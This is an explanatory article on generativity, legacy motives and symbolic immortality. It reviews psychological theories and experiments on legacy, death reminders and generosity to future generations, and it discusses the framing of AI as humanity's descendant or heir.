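# Generativity, symbolic immortality and the idea of AI as humanity's heir

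## What are generativity, legacy motives and symbolic immortality?

Generativity is people's concern for the generations after them and what they do about it, such as raising children, teaching, founding things or keeping a tradition going. The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson introduced the term in 1950, and psychologists now study it alongside two related ideas. A legacy motive is the wish that one's actions will go on affecting others after one's death. Symbolic immortality is the sense that one lives on through something that outlasts the body, such as a family, a body of work or a nation. Some technologists now describe artificial intelligence as humanity's child or heir. This description may appeal to the same wishes, but testing that takes care, because the wishes differ and something that satisfied one might do nothing for the others.

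The Catalan architect Antoni Gaudí is a useful example for thinking about these ideas. He was 31 when he took over the Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona, from Francisco de Paula del Villar, who had drawn the original design in 1882, according to Sagrada Família's *History of the Basílica*. Gaudí worked on the church for more than forty years and, according to Sagrada Família's *Antoni Gaudí*, devoted the last twelve to it completely. In June 1926 a tram struck him on his way to prayers, and he died three days later, with most of the church still unbuilt. Among the things he left behind, Sagrada Família (2019) lists a plaster model of the naves large enough to walk through, a finished model of the sacristy dome and a detailed drawing of one façade. For the tower of the Virgin Mary, he had settled only the basic shape and height.

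Other architects had to finish the Sagrada Família, and Gaudí knew that their taste would affect the result, but he told people that this did not bother him. The basilica's *Antoni Gaudí. Humanism and spirituality* includes his saying, "Great temples have never been the work of just one architect." The basilica chose the sayings in this collection for its visitors, so they are more useful as illustrations of a way of thinking than as evidence of what motivated him.

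The story could have gone two other ways. In one, builders finish the church and everybody forgets who designed it. In the other, work stops in 1926 and visitors still come to admire four towers by the famous Gaudí. People who want to make a lasting difference should prefer the first outcome, and people who want later generations to think well of them should prefer the second. Psychologists call these wishes the impact legacy motive and the reputation legacy motive. In *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation*, Zha, Li and Zhang (2026) follow earlier researchers in making this distinction, and they measure each motive with its own four questionnaire items. Gaudí's remarks lean towards impact, though a man can also win admiration by disclaiming glory. The Gaudí Foundation's *Gaudí the Man* also reports his warning that vanity carries artists away because they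 create a piece of glory.

Neither motive is quite the same as generativity, which is directed at people who come later, such as the congregation, the masons and the younger architects who needed a model they could walk into. A person can care about them without wanting to leave a mark, or want to leave a mark on people they care nothing about. Symbolic immortality is different again because it is a feeling that a person has while alive. Gaudí might have looked at his plaster columns and felt that he would continue in the stone, or he might simply have wanted Barcelona to have the church. As a devout Catholic, he presumably also expected to live on in heaven, and would not have needed a building for that.

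### Generativity and its opposite

Erikson divided life into eight stages, each with a tension to resolve. Adolescents have to work out an identity, and young adults have to manage intimacy. The seventh stage, the longest, covers the middle of adult life, and its tension is between generativity and stagnation. By then, people ideally know who they are and have learned to love someone else, and their attention widens to the young and the unborn. *A Validation of a Measure of Generativity* (de St. Aubin, 1993) quotes Erikson's definition of generativity as "primarily the concern in establishing and guiding the next generation".

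Erikson deliberately chose the unfamiliar word "generativity". He thought "creativity" and "productivity" missed something biological, the drive to have children and make them secure. He found "parental sense" too narrow, because the same drive can go into works, plans and ideas, including ones meant for distant generations. That flexibility later makes it possible to ask whether a machine could be an object of generativity.

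Stagnation is the inability to be generative. Erikson traced it to early childhood impressions, faulty identification with one's parents, and excessive self-love in people who have strained too hard to make themselves who they are. He also thought some people stagnate because they lack a faith he called "belief in the species", which would lead them to see a child as welcome and entrusted to the community. So on Erikson's view, a person can fail to care for the future because of a judgement about humanity, not only because of a private injury.

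The personality psychologist Dan McAdams, whose work de St. Aubin's thesis builds on, doubted that generative concerns arrive in one fixed stage of a sequence. In 1992 he and de St. Aubin published a model that replaces the stage with seven connected parts:

1. Cultural demand is the pressure that adults feel from their culture to take responsibility for younger people, or to keep certain values and traditions going.
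2. Inner desire is the person's own need, and it has two sides: a wish not to die, or at least to achieve some symbolic immortality, and a need to be needed.
3. Concern is a general, conscious care for the next generation. It grows out of demand and desire.
4. Belief in the species, the phrase McAdams and de St. Aubin took from Erikson, is the conviction that the human enterprise is worthwhile.
5. Commitment turns concern into goals and decisions.
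6. Action means creating something, maintaining something from the past, or offering what one has created or maintained to other people.
7. Narration is the story that people tell themselves about their own generative efforts, as part of the larger story of their lives.

Inner desire has two sides. The wish for symbolic immortality is agentic, which in this literature means that the person wants to extend the self beyond one body and one lifetime. The need to be needed is communal, and it can be met only if someone else actually needs something. In an earlier account, McAdams treated agency and communion as consecutive steps. A person first makes something that extends the self, such as a child, a building or a car-pool plan, and then hands it over as a gift. On that account, Gaudí's plaster models belong to the first step and his calm about other architects' taste belongs to the second,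 which he could not have completed without letting go of the design.

De St. Aubin compares belief in the species to a superconductor between cultural demand and commitment. Without this belief, someone may feel every pressure to provide for posterity and still make no plans, because he does not think his community deserves the gift. This part of the model remains theory, because the instruments in the thesis measure only concern, action and narration. The concern questionnaire, the Loyola Generativity Scale, also combines different kinds of legacy in one total. It asks people both whether they have made things that had an impact on others and whether they think others will remember them long after they die.

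### What people pass on

The psychologist John Kotre thought that Erikson had treated several different things as one and had missed generativity's darker side. In *Outliving the Self* (1984), he defined generativity as the desire to put something of oneself into "forms of life and work that will outlive the self". He distinguished four types by what a person passes on, and gave examples of each in *The Generative Way of Life* (Kotre, 1998). Biological generativity is begetting, bearing and nursing children. Parental generativity is rearing them and initiating them into a family's way of life. Technical generativity is teaching skills, such as woodwork, surgery or computer programming. Cultural generativity is conserving, renovating or creating a system of meaning, which consists of the beliefs and values behind the skills.

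Each type can take either the self-extending or the caring form. The examples below adapt those de St. Aubin reproduces from Kotre's book.

| Type | What passes on | Self-extending form | Caring form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Genes, blood, milk | Wanting a pregnancy to prove one's virility or womanhood | Wanting a pregnancy in order to care for a child |
| Parental | A family's way of life | Moulding the child in one's own image | Letting the child develop in its own way |
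| Technical | Skills and procedures | "Do it my way" | "Do it the right way as you can" |
| Cultural | Beliefs, values, theories | A cult leader who draws veneration to himself | A leader who sacrifices a career for a cause |

Kotre held that generativity is an impulse people can channel into vice as well as virtue, and that a person's legacy may be one of destruction. He also described generative people who help later generations by not passing something on, such as a parent who grew up with abuse and refuses to repeat it, or a physician who stops performing a traditional but questionable operation. Kotre called such people intergenerational buffers. They are hard to reconcile with any view that generativity simply means passing on more of oneself.

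Erikson and Kotre therefore disagree about what matters. If generativity is care for those who come later, what matters is how things go for them, but if it is an impulse to outlive the self, what matters is how much of the self survives, and the recipients are a means to that end. Later definitions tend to combine the two ideas. *The Generative Society* describes commitment to the next generation through activities that "aim to leave a positive legacy of the self". People usually don't have to choose between the two, because the children who benefit also carry on the family. They would have to choose if an heir carried a great deal forward but had no needs of its own.

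Kotre's cultural type of generativity has the widest audience, potentially all of mankind, and the least predictable results. Nobody who introduces a new idea can know in advance what a culture will do with it.

### Living on, symbolically and literally

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton approached the same subject by considering death. In an essay in Partisan Review, he described a need to maintain an inner sense of continuity with what came before one's own life and what will go on after it (Lifton, 1970). He listed five ways people satisfy this need.

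In the biological mode, people live on through, or in, their descendants. The sociologist Michael Kearl, in his encyclopedia entry *Immortality, Symbolic*, notes that this sense of living on can extend to a tribe or a nation. He also gives the example of a Californian woman who in 1999 bore her husband's child from sperm that doctors had extracted thirty hours after his death. In the creative mode, people live on through their works and influence, as Gaudí does through his church. Kearl cites the biologist Richard Dawkins's comparison that a person's genetic contribution halves with each generation, while a good tune or poem may survive intact.

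The theological mode is the conquest of death through religion, as in Christian resurrection or the Hindu cycle of rebirths. In the natural mode, a person identifies with nature, which extends endlessly in time, as a conservationist who has saved a wetland might. Kearl also includes in this mode, a little oddly, a spacecraft that has left the solar system and will fly on after the sun has died. It is the only human artefact on his list with no people near it. The last mode, the experiential, is a state of feeling so intense that time and death seem to vanish. Mystics seek it, and Kearl mentions childbirth and athletic effort as other occasions for it. This mode does not depend on the future, so no heir of any kind could add to it.

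The other modes depend on the future. Lifton thought that the mere existence of nuclear weapons called every mode of immortality into question, because symbolic immortality needs something to remain. For example, a person can feel that he lives on in his grandchildren only if he can believe that there will be grandchildren.

In *The Denial of Death* (1973), the anthropologist Ernest Becker made the much stronger claim that the fear of death is a main motive for human activity, and that people design much of what they do to avoid death or to deny that it is their final destiny. He described societies as hero systems, which offer grand and humble roles through which people earn a feeling of lasting significance. People build temples, skyscrapers and three-generation families hoping these will outlast decay. Becker warned that this feeling of significance may rest on a fiction. Lifton granted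 that a sense of immortality can get mixed up with denial, but insisted that it is much more than that and is itself life-enhancing. Becker would therefore have seen Gaudí's devotion as a defence against the fear of death, while Lifton would have allowed that it was also a truthful perception of his place in a long history.

Social psychologists turned Becker's thesis into a theory they could test in the laboratory. Terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in the 1980s, holds that the drive to stay alive, combined with the knowledge that one will die, produces potentially paralysing anxiety. Kelley and Schmeichel (2015), in *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, summarise two main defences against it. People bolster a cultural worldview that gives life order and meaning, and they maintain their own worth by striving to live up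 to that worldview's standards of value, which promises them literal or symbolic immortality. Researchers test the theory mainly by reminding participants that they will die, a procedure called mortality salience.

Literal immortality is the continued existence of the person. The abstract of *Literal vs. Symbolic Immortality* describes it as conscious life after death, and symbolic immortality as the survival of the essence of one's self or identity. Lifton counted belief in an afterlife, his theological mode, as a form of symbolic immortality, whereas terror management researchers count it as literal. Their convention is more useful because it depends on a definite question, whether the person is supposed to still exist, and it also helps classify technological cases. Lifton himself saw cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, as a return to the most literal kind of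 quest for immortality.

Digital technology makes it easier to confuse immortality for others with immortality for oneself, a distinction Mou, Lan and Lu (2025) draw in *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality*. Even a fluent chatbot that talks like a dead woman preserves something of her for her family, as photographs and letters do. Only a transfer of her consciousness into a computer, if that were possible, would preserve her for herself.

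### Descendants and successors

The descendant framing describes AI as humanity's child, offspring or descendant, rather than as a tool or a rival. An AI heir is an AI system that people regard as carrying human projects, values or culture forward after the people who began them. The framing cannot rest on biological generativity in Kotre's sense, since a machine receives no genes, blood or milk. It has to rest on the other things that parents and teachers pass on, which are an upbringing, skills and a system of meaning. The framing can still hold, because Erikson's idea of generativity included works and ideas, and an adopted child is as much an heir as a biological one. But anyone who calls a machine a descendant should explain what it has inherited.

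Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or good, for AI to replace humanity. The descendant framing is a claim about kinship, and a person can hold it without being a successionist. Someone might call AI our child and mean that people owe it a careful upbringing, or that it will look after them later on, and expect humans and AI to live side by side as parents and grown children do. Most parents hope that their children will outlive them, but very few would let their children hasten their deaths. A person can also be a successionist without feeling any kinship with AI, for example because they think machines would lead better lives than humans.

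Generativity, legacy motives and symbolic immortality all start from the fact that a person is going to die, and concern what comes afterwards. Humanity as a whole is not in that situation, or at least not on any timescale that people plan for, and ordinary generations already hand human projects on without anything replacing the species. Moving from "AI is our descendant" to "AI may take our place" therefore requires a further premise, for instance that the human enterprise matters and could go on just as well without humans. Erikson's "belief in the species" is ambiguous on this point. De St. Aubin interprets it as faith in the worth of the human enterprise, which might conceivably continue without us, but Erikson himself wrote that such faith makes a child welcome.

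## Do generativity and legacy motives change how people act toward later generations?

Erikson and McAdams both expected concern for later generations to lead to action. Some psychologists have tested this by measuring people's concern with a questionnaire and checking whether high scorers behave differently. Others have prompted people to think about their legacy and checked whether they then give more away. Both kinds of research suggest that the motives affect behaviour, but the effects are modest, and the questionnaire research cannot show causation.

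### What the questionnaires measure

The most common questionnaire is the Loyola Generativity Scale, which McAdams and de St. Aubin published in 1992. Respondents rate how well each of twenty statements describes them. One, quoted in *Validation of the Generative Acts Scale-Chinese Version (GAS-C)*, is "I feel as though I have made a difference to many people." Others, about being needed and trying to pass on what one has learned, also appear in the short version in *Generativity and Gendered Pathways to Health*, where respondents rate each statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The statements cover both the communal and agentic sides of McAdams's model, so two people can get the same total with different combinations of the two.

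Someone could agree with every statement on the scale and do nothing for anyone, so McAdams and de St. Aubin also wrote the fifty-item Generative Behavior Checklist. Respondents mark how often in the past two months they have performed specific acts, such as teaching somebody a skill. People who score higher on the scale also tend to report more of these acts, according to *How do question-answer exchanges among generations matter for children's happiness?* One complaint in the Chinese validation study is that the checklist has no items purely about caregiving, such as serving meals to grandchildren. A grandmother who cooks for three children every day could therefore get a lower score than she deserves.

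Both instruments also rely on what people know and will admit about themselves. To look for the inner desire in McAdams's model, some researchers instead use the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people make up stories about ambiguous pictures. *Does generativity matter?*, a meta-analysis of generativity at work, lists this test among several alternatives to the Loyola scale.

*Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency* summarises research linking high scores on the Loyola scale to social engagement, including volunteering, and to more religious and political engagement. High scorers tend to be authoritative parents, meaning both warm and firm, and their children tend to do better. High scorers also have more support from family and friends, and report greater wellbeing and life satisfaction.

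Almost all of this evidence is correlational, and the influence could run the other way. A father whose children are thriving has good reason to agree that he has made a difference to people, and a woman with many friends is more likely to feel needed because her friends do need her. Some of the items describe a person's circumstances more than they measure a motive. A sociable, cheerful temperament might also produce both high generativity scores and high life satisfaction. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to care about posterity for decades, so questionnaires alone won't establish what causes what.

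The wish to leave a legacy may also combine different motives. Newton, Herr, Pollack and McAdams (2014) treated narcissism and generativity as two components of legacy. If they are right, a questionnaire that measures only the wish to leave a legacy will predict behaviour badly when the two motives would lead to different choices, for example when a donor's hospital could do more good under somebody else's name.

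Researchers have also compared people's legacy motives with how much they pledge to charity. In a pilot study reported in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) measured the legacy motives of 245 Americans, told them they might win a $10 bonus in a lottery, and let them pledge part of it to a tree-planting charity. The quarter with the weakest legacy motives pledged $1.75 on average, and the quarter with the strongest pledged $3.41. The gap is large partly because it compares the two ends of the range. Over the whole sample, the standardised coefficient was 0.23, so legacy scores accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in pledges.

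Zha and colleagues found a link of about the same size in China, where 505 people decided how much of a 10-yuan participation fee to donate. Donation had a correlation of 0.24 with legacy motivation, 0.28 with the impact motive and 0.17 with the reputation motive. The participants were 25 years old on average, so most were well short of middle age, when Erikson thought generativity became prominent. *Perceived Responsibility, Legacy Motivation and Future Vividness*, a third study, by Syropoulos, Markowitz and Shrum, found among 1,211 people that legacy motivation was associated with pro-environmental behaviour independently of a sense of responsibility to future generations. This makes it less likely that legacy motivation is just conscientiousness, although it doesn't rule out other hidden causes.

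### The intergenerational dilemma

Experiments can provide better evidence of causation, and most of them use the intergenerational dilemma, which Kimberly Wade-Benzoni, a management researcher at Duke University, has studied for more than two decades. In this kind of dilemma, the interests of the people deciding conflict with those of people in the future. Wade-Benzoni and Tost (2009), in *The Egoism and Altruism of Intergenerational Behavior*, identify two features that make it unusual. The present group has all the power because later people have no say, and it leaves before the consequences arrive, so nobody can repay or punish it. Someone who wastes water in a drought, by contrast, will suffer the shortage along with everyone else.

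In one experiment on this dilemma, Wade-Benzoni gave employees of an American university $7 each to divide between themselves and a later participant. Whatever they left would grow by 50% before the later participant received it. Hurlstone, Price and colleagues describe the experiment in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*.

An employee who keeps all $7 leaves nothing for the next person. Any money she leaves grows by half, so if she leaves everything, the next person gets $10.50. If she splits the money evenly, she has $3.50 and the next person gets $5.25. For both to end up with the same amount, she has to keep $4.20 and leave $2.80. Each dollar she leaves raises their combined total by 50 cents but reduces her own share by a dollar.

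Each dollar she leaves gives the other person $1.50. On a simple calculation, she should leave it if she values a dollar in that person's pocket at more than about 67 cents in her own. Suppose she values a dollar for a colleague today at 90 cents, takes a fifth off if the recipient is a stranger, and takes another fifth off if the recipient has to wait six months. A stranger's dollar today is then worth 72 cents to her, and so is a colleague's dollar in six months, so she would leave the money in either case. But a stranger's dollar in six months is worth only about 58 cents, so she would keep the money.

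The percentages are invented, and real people are rarely so all-or-nothing, but Wade-Benzoni did vary both kinds of distance. She told participants that the recipient would take part either the same day or in six months, and that the recipient was either a staff member at the same university or a student at another one. People left less when the wait was longer or when the recipient was more distant. Psychologists call this intergenerational discounting, the preference for a smaller benefit to oneself now over a larger benefit to other people later.

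Distance from later generations discourages people from acting on their behalf, but Wade-Benzoni and Tost argue that the same situation also gives people reasons to be generous. Many people feel responsible for those who are completely in their power and cannot object, and a decision whose effects outlast the person making it is an ideal chance to leave a legacy. Whether people are passing on benefits or burdens also matters. In the six experiments in *Leaving a legacy*, Wade-Benzoni, Sondak and Galinsky found that people allocating burdens became more concerned with their legacy, felt more guilt and shame, and were more generous to the later group than people allocating benefits.

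People also respond to how their predecessors behaved. Medical Xpress (2018) describes five experiments by Wade-Benzoni and her co-workers in which participants decided how much to take for themselves and how much to leave for those who came next. Participants left more when they learned that earlier people had meant to be generous, and less when they learned that earlier people had been selfish. The researchers then repeated the last experiment, but first had participants write a short essay about the impact they would like to have on future generations. These participants no longer copied selfish predecessors.

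Hurlstone and colleagues tested legacy messages in a group game. Six players each had $40 and could pay some of it into a shared climate account over ten rounds. Each player also had a separate endowment of $45, which was safe if the account reached $120. If it did not, the players had a 90% chance of losing the endowments. In one condition, players would collect the $45 themselves the next day. A player who paid a fair share of $20 towards a successful target went home with $65, compared with $40 if nobody paid and the endowments were lost. In the other conditions, the $45 would pay for planting trees, so a player who paid a fair share went home with only $20, less than the $40 they would have kept by paying nothing. Nine out of ten groups reached the target when players would collect the endowments themselves, compared with two out of ten when the money would go to trees.

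Ten more groups played for the trees but also read three short passages during the game, and seven of these groups reached the target. One passage reminded players that they would die, another described how helpless future people are, and the third recalled the soldiers who fought in the Second World War for the sake of those who came after. The death reminder did not seem to be the main reason groups gave more. Groups put in an average of $32.00 in the rounds after reading it, $34.00 after the passage on helplessness and $39.20 after the one on soldiers. The groups that read nothing put in about $26 in comparable rounds.

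This result is encouraging, but ten groups per condition is a small number. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about 7% that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as two against seven, just outside the usual 5% cut-off. Players also read passages stating explicitly that they had a responsibility to act on climate change. Some may have contributed because of that argument, and the legacy motive may have had little effect.

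### Writing about how one wants to be remembered

After their pilot, Zaval and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that did not mention death. They recruited 312 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group spent about six and a half minutes writing an essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The other wrote nothing. Everyone then answered questions about climate change and decided how much of a bonus to donate to an environmental charity.

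| | No essay | Essay | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | $2.31 | $3.34 | 0.34 |
| Share who donated anything | 61% | 70% | not given |
| Intention to act on climate change (1 to 6) | 2.73 | 3.05 | 0.36 |
| Climate-change beliefs (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 5.39 | 0.23 |
| Legacy motives (1 to 6) | 4.19 | 4.47 | 0.27 |

The effect size d is the average gap between the two groups relative to how much people vary within each group. A d of 0.34 is small to medium. If you picked one essay writer and one non-writer at random, the essay writer would be more generous about six times in ten.

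The donations cost participants less than the amounts they pledged. In the pilot, the researchers drew one lottery winner and donated the amount that person had chosen. If they did the same in the experiment, a participant who pledged $3.34 gave up about one cent on average. People may well be more careful with money they already have.

A bigger problem is that the comparison group wrote nothing, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of thinking about one's legacy from the effect of spending six minutes thinking about anything worthy. The instructions also invited people to consider how they would have a positive impact on others, for example through skills they might teach, so an essay nominally about being remembered was partly about generativity. Zaval and colleagues tried to isolate the legacy motive afterwards with three questions about leaving a positive legacy, leaving a mark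 on society and caring what future generations think of you. But the statistical evidence that the essay raised donations by raising scores on these questions was weak (p = 0.13).

In their follow-up experiments, the essay seemed to affect behaviour only where people felt some personal control over the outcome. It also seemed to affect decisions about people's own future health and finances, which have nothing to do with later generations. This suggests the essay may work partly by making the future in general feel closer, and only partly by appealing to a wish to leave something behind.

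No direct replication of the experiment seems to have appeared since 2015. That is a reason for caution because the essay is a form of priming, in which researchers bring an idea to mind and then test whether it influences an apparently separate choice. Psychologists have repeated priming studies in many laboratories at once more than a dozen times, and almost none of these attempts reproduced the original effect. However, several minutes of deliberate writing about one's legacy is a much stronger prompt than the briefly shown words and subtle cues in the most notorious priming studies.

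Related experiments have found effects in the same direction. In the four studies reported in *The Andrew Carnegie Effect* (Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni, 2025), people who reflected on their legacy before dividing their wealth among possible beneficiaries left more to charities and less to their families. The studies had 3,656 participants, most of them white Americans. Goya-Tocchetto described the effect on individual giving as small to medium in a University at Buffalo account (2023). Three of the research teams in this area share members, however, so the findings are not fully independent.

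### Impact without reputation

Most of these experiments do not separate the wish to make a difference from the wish for a good reputation. Zha and colleagues separated the two and also looked at where the wish to make a difference might come from. They suspected that people who feel that nature is "ours" are more willing to protect it for later generations. They call this feeling collective psychological ownership, which is distinct from legal ownership.

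In their survey, people with a stronger sense of ownership donated slightly more (a correlation of 0.16). A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link passes through a third variable, indicated that the impact motive accounted for most of this link. The indirect effect through impact was 0.11, and the one through reputation was 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

They then ran two experiments with an intergenerational goods game. Each participant joined two virtual players and received ten tokens to keep or put into a shared "forest" account. If the three put in at least fifteen tokens in total, the next generation of players got resources to continue. Otherwise the game ended for all later players.

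In the ownership experiment, half of the 180 participants read a description of nature that repeatedly used the word "our", and the other half read a neutral description. The first group contributed 6.74 tokens on average and the second 6.30, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The "our" text also raised the impact motive slightly, from 5.78 to 5.99 on a seven-point scale, but had no reliable effect on the reputation motive.

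In an experiment on legacy, Zha and colleagues assigned 230 people to write about making an impact, write about their reputation, or join a control group. The impact writers contributed an average of 6.48 tokens, reliably more than the control group's 5.67, with an effect size of nearly 0.6. The reputation writers contributed 6.01, which was not reliably more than the control group. The experiment tested the legacy essay in another country and with a different outcome measure, and it is probably the closest there has been to a replication of Zaval and colleagues' study.

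The results don't quite support the conclusion that the wish to make a difference motivates people and the wish for a good name doesn't. The reputation writers' average giving fell between that of the other two groups, and Zha and colleagues do not report a direct test of impact writers against reputation writers. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the difference of 0.47 tokens would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The participants were also anonymous, unlike wealthy donors who ask for their names on buildings, so giving more could not have improved their reputations, as Zha and colleagues point out.

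There are other reasons to be cautious about these figures. The control groups in the two experiments played the same game but differed by 0.63 tokens, which is more than the effect of the "our" text. Also, a fair share of the fifteen tokens was only five, and the average participant gave more than that in every condition. An extra token might have helped if a partner gave too little, but once the group had passed fifteen, it did nothing more for the next generation.

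Zha and colleagues add that these effects depend on people believing their actions can change the future outcome, a condition they take from earlier work and did not test. Both their game and the climate game met it by design, since players knew exactly what their contributions would achieve. Hurlstone and colleagues promised players, in a signed letter, that success would plant 72 trees that would store carbon for eighty years. They expected a vaguer cause, such as a campaign against fossil fuels, to motivate people less. Most legacies outside the laboratory are vague in this way, so the experiments may overstate the motive's effect in ordinary life.

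### Heirs who are not human

These experiments show that an heir need not be a relative. People gave up money for strangers they would never meet, and in the studies by Paek and colleagues, thinking about legacy shifted money away from the family. Mentors and adults without children can likewise be generative. But all the recipients in these experiments were human, so they cannot show how generous people would be to a machine.

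Wade-Benzoni and Tost define a generation as any person or group that holds a role for a limited time and then gives way to another, so their definition does not depend on descent either. The successive architects of the Sagrada Família are generations in this sense. If an AI system one day took over the design work, it would be the next holder of the role, so calling it a successor would be a fairly small stretch.

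But the dilemma also requires the later party to have interests, because the experiments measure how much people will sacrifice to make somebody else better off. If an AI system has no welfare of its own, leaving it something benefits nobody unless it passes the benefit on. People might still be willing to do so. They gladly leave money to charities, which have no welfare of their own either, because they expect the charities to help somebody. So the findings give some support to the idea that people could accept an AI as a trustee of what they leave behind. They give much less support to the idea that people would leave things for the AI's own sake, and none bear on whether people would accept a future with no human beneficiaries.

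If legacy motives need a sense of control, the idea of AI as an heir should stir them more strongly in the people who build AI than in the public. Someone training a model can reasonably think that today's choices will affect what later systems value, much as Gaudí could think that his plaster models would affect the finished church. Most other people have no such influence over AI.

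## Does awareness of death create the wish to leave something behind?

Asking people how they want future generations to remember them seems to make them somewhat more generous, but this effect doesn't explain where the wish for a legacy comes from. Becker thought the wish came from the fear of death, and terror management theorists have tested his idea for almost forty years.

The idea combines three claims, some of which could be true without the others: people want something of themselves to outlast death, reminders of death strengthen that wish, and fulfilling it makes death less frightening. A retired teacher could want her old pupils to remember her without worrying about death, while a colleague who does worry might get no comfort from his pupils. Nearly all the experiments test the claim about reminders, and repeat experiments by other psychologists have given it little support.

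### How a mortality salience experiment works

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Mortality Salience on Intergenerational Altruism*, used the standard procedure. They recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk and told them that the study had several short, independent parts. In the key part, presented as a mental simulation exercise, they randomly assigned each person to one of three writing tasks. Some participants described the emotions that the thought of their own death aroused, and then what would happen to them physically as they died and afterwards. Others answered the same two questions about going to the dentist. The rest described an ordinary trip to buy groceries.

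The dentist group helps rule out mood as an explanation. People who had just written about death might behave differently from people who had written about groceries simply because they felt gloomy. A visit to the dentist is unpleasant but not fatal, so mood is a less likely explanation for a difference between the death and dentist groups. Hu and colleagues measured mood with a twenty-item questionnaire and found that the death and dentist groups felt about equally bad, and both felt worse than the grocery group.

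Participants then spent about a minute on a word-search puzzle, a delay that the theory requires. It holds that people who are consciously thinking about death deal with the thought directly, for example by turning off the news or telling themselves that they aren't in a high-risk group, as *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* explains. They turn to symbolic defences, such as their culture's values, only once the thought has left their awareness. An experimenter who measures too early should therefore miss the effect.

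Finally, participants answer a questionnaire they believe is unrelated, and the researchers compare the groups. The classic outcome is worldview defence. For example, American participants read one essay in favour of the United States and one against it, and the theory predicts that those who have written about death will prefer the pro-American writer more strongly than the control group does. Hu and colleagues chose an outcome closer to legacy, asking whether the needs of current or future generations should have priority.

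### Death and the desire for children

If awareness of death creates a wish to continue, it might make people want more children. In *From the Grave to the Cradle*, Wisman and Goldenberg (2005) found in three studies that men wanted more children after a death reminder than after various control topics, but women did not. The researchers suspected that career ambitions kept women from responding the same way, because a career is another way to earn lasting significance and children can get in its way. In a fourth study, they made having children and having a career seem compatible, and women then also wanted more children after thinking about death.

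This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers can count an increase in the desired number of children as confirmation and attribute the lack of an increase to interference from some other defence.

Fritsche and colleagues also reported in 2007 that death reminders increased the desire for offspring. *From Grave to Cradle*, a 2010 London School of Economics poster by Mathews, used survey questions instead of the essays most researchers use. Questions about adult mortality raised the ideal number of children that men gave but not the number that women gave. Questions about child mortality had no clear effect, and questions about dental health changed nothing. The poster is slight evidence, but it found the same difference between men and women with a different method.

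Life history theory, a branch of evolutionary biology, offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve symbolic immortality. An animal in a dangerous place that waits too long to breed may die without offspring, so signs of danger should make it breed earlier. Griskevicius, Delton and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental Contingency in Life History Strategies*, tested this in people and found that how mortality cues affected their wish to have children sooner depended heavily on their socioeconomic background. People who want a child after thinking about death might therefore be responding to danger rather than trying to live on.

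Adoption could help tell these explanations apart, because an adopted child carries none of the parent's genes. *Self‐transcendence as a psychological parenthood motive* reports that death reminders strengthened people's wish to transcend themselves through parenthood but not their other reasons for wanting children. Reminders also made some participants more willing to adopt, even when the child was fourteen and already largely raised. This suggests that the wish can extend to an heir who is not a biological relative, but effects found only in a subgroup often turn out to be flukes.

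### Death and generosity towards the future

Wade-Benzoni, Tost, Hernandez and Larrick (2012) tested the link between death and legacy most directly. Reminders of death led participants to give more money to a charity that would help needy people in the future than to one that would help them now, and to allocate more resources to other people in the future. The control group read a newspaper article and wrote about its author's style. Because that task was not unpleasant, the experiment did not rule out low mood as the cause.

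Hu and colleagues included the dentist for exactly this reason. After dropouts and a few exclusions, they had 299 participants.

| | Death | Dentist | Groceries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 95 | 99 | 105 |
| Negative mood (1 to 5) | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.39 |
| Put future generations first | 63.2% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| Importance of social goals (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| Importance of ecological goals (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 4.01 | 4.07 |

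People who wrote about death were more likely to put future generations first than people who wrote about groceries, and chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.013). The gap between those who wrote about death and those who wrote about the dentist was smaller and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). So the study doesn't show that thinking about death had any effect beyond that of an ordinary unpleasant thought.

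The study doesn't rule out an effect either. If writing about death raised concern for future generations by 12 percentage points more than writing about the dentist, a study this small, with fewer than a hundred people per group, would detect the difference only about four times in ten. Participants also only had to state an opinion, so they gave up nothing by favouring future generations.

The last two rows of the table fit poorly with the idea that awareness of death makes people care about posterity. Hu and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and combating climate change. Participants who had written about death rated the social goals lower than either of the other groups did. They also rated the ecological goals lower than those who had written about groceries, but that difference fell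 just short of statistical significance. Hu and colleagues suggest that Americans who had just thought about death were defending their own culture against a global agenda.

That may be right, but the theory can then explain both why people reminded of death care more about future generations and why they care less about goals intended to help those generations. In Hurlstone and colleagues' climate game, too, participants contributed less after reading the passage about death than after reading the passage about soldiers.

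Kelley and Schmeichel tested the more basic question of whether thinking about death makes the future seem more valuable. They had 118 students write about either death or a painful dental procedure, then make hypothetical choices between $50 now and a larger sum in three months. The later sum rose in steps of $5 up to $100, and the researchers recorded when each student began to prefer waiting. Students who wrote about death would wait for $66.67 on average, compared with $72.84 for those who wrote about the dental procedure.

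Kelley and Schmeichel's paper probably describes its discount-rate scale the wrong way round. It reports average rates of 0.33 for the death writers and 0.46 for the dental writers, and it says that smaller numbers mean people value the future less, which would contradict the dollar amounts. But the rates are the extra money each group demanded, as a fraction of $50, so smaller numbers should mean that people value the future more, and the finding probably stands.

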